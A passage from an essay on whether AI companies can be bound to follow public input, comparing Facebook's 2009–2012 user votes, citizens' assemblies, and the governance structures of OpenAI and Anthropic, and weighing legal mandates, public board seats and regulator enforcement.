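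Abiri's best example is a dispute over military use, which no exercise about a chatbot's behaviour would have settled. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Claude's constitution does not cover models built for the military, so the dispute was about the terms of a contract. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that legislatures and the public, rather than one chief executive, should decide such questions.

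*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that people in a democracy can tell a government what they want beforehand and also withdraw their consent after seeing what it does. Better surveys would not let people withdraw their consent, so the paper proposes ways for members of the public to report problems together once an AI system is in use. A participant who told OpenAI in 2025 how a model should discuss politics had no comparable way to object if a later model behaved differently.

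Governments can also consult people without giving them power. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public agencies have become good at recording what communities say about AI without letting it limit what the agencies do. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and its subtitle describes policymakers as "not really listening". Having a government run an exercise instead of a company would not be enough to make it democratic, although voters can at least remove a government that ignores them.

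The organizers never claimed to have handed over control. OpenAI described its grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. Huang and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed public input into how companies are organized or governed, and worried that their work might distract from it. They published their data and listed many of their subjective choices, which made their work easier to criticize. Testing the methods before requiring a company to obey the results also made sense, because opinions that change daily, unrepresentative samples and misunderstood answers could all lead to bad decisions.

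This defence is convincing for the 2023 experiments, but it weakens as the methods improve. By 2025 OpenAI had a working process for turning public rankings into changes to its rules. Even with imperfect methods, it could have promised to adopt a limited class of changes, or to explain each refusal to the participants and let them vote again.

There is less evidence for the critics' claim that the exercises lend companies legitimacy. Two of the teams that OpenAI funded found that participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. That could lead them to trust the companies more or to demand a real say. To show that the exercises weaken democratic control, critics would need evidence that the exercises reduce support for regulation or that companies use them to argue against it. OpenAI's 2023 announcement argued for regulation, though a company facing a costly law might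 be tempted to use its public-input programme to argue that the law is unnecessary.

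## What could make AI companies keep to public input

AI companies have let the public influence some of their models' rules, but nothing obliges them to continue. A pessimist would expect them to listen less as they grow richer:

1. A company follows public input only while it chooses to.
2. Following the input costs more as the company's decisions become more valuable.
3. Outside pressure weakens as the company and its owners gain political influence.
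4. Public input therefore survives only where it is cheap.

The first premise is true of all the companies' exercises so far. Whether the rest follows depends on how costs and pressure change. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise to the public when:

Cost of keeping it < cost of lost trust + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

If the amount a company stands to gain by breaking a promise grows tenfold and the amount it expects to lose stays the same, the company may break a promise it used to keep. But the expected loss can grow too, for example if legislators pass stricter laws. Leaders may also keep a promise because they think it is right, which this comparison leaves out.

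### Facebook's user votes

The closest precedent is Facebook, which in 2009 began letting users vote on changes to its rules and promised to treat a result as binding if more than 30% of them took part. Only 0.32% of about 200 million users voted the first time, and about 75% of those voters preferred the new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook accepted the result despite the low turnout. It also said it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, which quotes researchers who had dismissed the vote as "democracy theatre".

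The turnout threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when 342,632 of 900 million users voted and Facebook treated the result as advice (Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*). That December, users voted on changes that would end the voting system and let Facebook combine its data with Instagram's. Schrage (2012) reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters (88%) wanted to keep the existing rules. Facebook adopted the changes because turnout was below 1%, although it had earlier waived the threshold when voters agreed with it.

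Facebook had a reasonable case against the votes. People who vote on a privacy policy probably worry about privacy more than most, and 0.07% of users is a weak mandate. The company also complained that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality (AFP, 2012, *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*). But the threshold was almost impossible to reach. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, while the number needed had risen from 60 million to 300 million because Facebook had grown. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, also objected that users had only a week to vote (eWeek, *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*).

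The timing fits the second premise. Facebook had sold shares to the public in May 2012, and its share price then fell, partly because investors worried about advertising revenue. Combining data from two services could help it sell advertising, so obeying the voters had become more expensive. But one case can't show that this was the reason.

The third premise is weaker. Facebook had also agreed to change some of its practices to avoid fines after an investigation by Ireland's data protection regulator, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. It agreed to these changes because the regulator could penalize it, although it ignored 589,141 of its users.

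### What governments do with citizens' assemblies

Elected governments also follow public input selectively. Many have set up citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations. A table on politicalreform.ie shows what had happened to the proposals from Ireland's Constitutional Convention by July 2018. The government never formally answered 12 recommendations on reforming the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, but most of them took effect in 2016. It agreed in principle to a referendum on the constitution's ban on blasphemy, but rejected both recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights, which could have obliged it to spend more.

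Ireland's next assembly recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion. Its advice mattered because a binding referendum followed in 2018, and voters removed the ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149, and his government weakened many others. *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens' Assemblies* (Duvic-Paoli, 2022) describes such assemblies as a possible remedy for governments' failure to pass ambitious climate laws, but the same governments decide what to do with the advice.

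These examples are too few to show how often governments adopt an assembly's recommendations. An overall rate would also be hard to interpret, because a government can choose a subject on which it already plans to act, and whoever calculates the rate has to decide whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted. About half of the deliberative processes in an OECD database were local, according to Česnulaitytė, and a town's decision about a park is weak evidence of whether an AI company would delay a model.

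Still, the examples suggest that costly recommendations can fail even when elected officials decide on them, and the public doesn't elect the leaders of AI companies.

### Whether the costs are really rising

Growth by itself doesn't make a company's promise to follow public input less affordable. Suppose a public panel asks a company to delay a new model by a month, and the model would add 10% to the company's revenue. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the delay would cost a company of that size about $560 million. A company a hundredth as large would lose $5.6 million, the same share of its revenue.

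Wealth from AI can make a fixed penalty trivial. California's SB 53 caps a developer's fine at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes that quarter.

Competition can also make a promise harder to keep. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for its share sale, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI, and will not slow down unless they do too. A rule about how fast Anthropic develops Claude could decide the outcome of that race, whereas one about how Claude discusses politics would hardly affect it. The second premise is therefore most convincing for decisions about speed, which the companies' public-input exercises have left out.

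Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if its safety measures were not ready for a more powerful model. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November 2026, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The original promise did not come from a public input exercise, but this is the nearest test of whether an AI company will keep a costly voluntary commitment. Dropping the promise could have been sensible, since a pause by one company might only have handed the lead to less careful rivals, but Anthropic itself decided whether to keep it.

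The companies did, however, allow more outside scrutiny. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

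A simple version of the pessimistic argument would not predict this, because both companies were richer than ever. But the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, so the arrangements may not have been entirely voluntary. They also cost much less than a pause. The evaluators can report a danger, which may help voters and legislators act, but they cannot stop a release or require a company to do what the public wants.

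### Who can overrule OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had fired him then left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff.

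OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI changed it after they intervened. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

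The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The foundation appoints and removes all of the company's directors, who may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The company must also give Jennings advance notice of significant governance changes. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and considers the rule about safety decisions the most important.

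Both attorneys general hold elected office, and they obtained changes to who controls OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable AI companies. That is evidence against the third premise. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

But they had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions. A state that wants to keep a company has a reason not to push it too hard. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall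 Street can veto*).

Critics also doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. A year later, nine of its 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The foundation received a stake in the company then worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), so strict safety decisions could reduce its wealth. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can make it do so without going to court.

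### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, describes two separate groups with power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, currently four of its seven members. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other three board members.

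Other shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. They "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing, quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the other shareholders' vote. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days.

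The public has no say in who becomes a trustee. Existing trustees choose new ones, and may serve any number of one-year terms (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Even if they judge the public interest well, they can't tell the company to delay a model, because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It has to work through the directors it elects. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus requiring managers to refer a dangerous release to the board.

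According to two accounts, people who own shares in Anthropic or work there can overrule the trust. In June, before the filing, Fried and Idan Reiter argued that the trust would be restrained because a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the agreement governing the trust was not public in early October, so its limits are hard for outsiders to assess.

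Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that duty, so someone who loses a job to Claude or objects to how it discusses politics can't sue on those grounds.

### Founders who can ignore investors

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, presents it as a way to develop AI responsibly when governments have barely limited the companies building it. The founders' voting power may be another reason for optimism. Investors usually want higher profits, and a chief executive they can dismiss may not dare to accept an expensive request from the public. Anthropic's founders don't have that fear. Amazon and Google together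 own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no ordinary votes.

Facebook is a warning against relying on freedom from shareholder pressure to make a company keep to public input. Mark Zuckerberg already controlled a majority of Facebook's shareholder votes in 2012, so other shareholders could not have forced him to end the user votes. Facebook ended them even though it could have afforded to keep them.

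Founders also have their own reasons to want profits. Anthropic's founders each held about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and each would still have about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. Anthropic must also pay its suppliers. Zinner puts the company's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, so a long delay could leave it struggling to pay its bills even if no shareholder complained.

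The founders' voting power protects them from the public as well as from investors. Even if pension funds bought every share on sale and voted for a binding public panel, the founders could defeat the proposal. Citizens would have to hope that the founders agreed with them, or persuade a government to intervene.

### Devices that could bind a company

A government could do this in several ways, which would work better together than alone.

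| Device | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Require a public panel before certain decisions | The company may consult the panel and ignore it |
| Public seats on the board | Give representatives of the public a vote | Other directors can outvote them |
| Duty to respond | Make the company publish its reasons for refusing a request | The company can still refuse |
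| Enforcement by a regulator | Check whether the company kept its promises, and punish it if not | The regulator needs evidence and large enough penalties |

The OECD recommends legal mandates for public deliberation in government. Its *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021) describes laws that require deliberation before certain decisions, or let citizens demand it by collecting signatures. A legislature could adapt these laws to AI companies and have an independent body choose the questions. Selecting participants at random would avoid Facebook's turnout problem. But a few hundred participants would not be accountable to anyone, so it might be better if their objection delayed a release until a regulator had decided, rather than blocking it permanently.

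Public seats on boards have a partial precedent in Germany, where workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees. The chair's casting vote still lets shareholders win a tie. A more powerful owner can also overrule directors who have a mission, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end a licence to sell the ice cream in Israel, but the next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter see this as a general danger of such arrangements, though they found only three companies that had tried them.

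A duty to respond to public input is easier to introduce and would expose a company that adopted only the easy requests. It would not have stopped Facebook from ending its user votes, since Facebook published its reasons and ended them anyway. The duty would be more useful if a regulator could reject poor responses.

California's SB 53 already makes some voluntary promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The case will test whether the state enforces these promises against a powerful company.

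The size of the penalty also matters. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for makers of general-purpose models. For a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter, that would be about $2 billion. A fine that large would outweigh the month's delay in the earlier example if the company expected to be caught and fined. Getting richer would not make the fine easier to ignore, because it grows with revenue. But if the law enforced only voluntary promises, companies could promise less, so it would also have to set minimum requirements.

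A company could bind itself to public input without waiting for a law. Facebook's users lost their right to vote because it was set out in policies that Facebook could rewrite. Anthropic's founders could support a charter amendment that gives a public panel defined powers and makes them hard to remove, as the company has already done for its trust.
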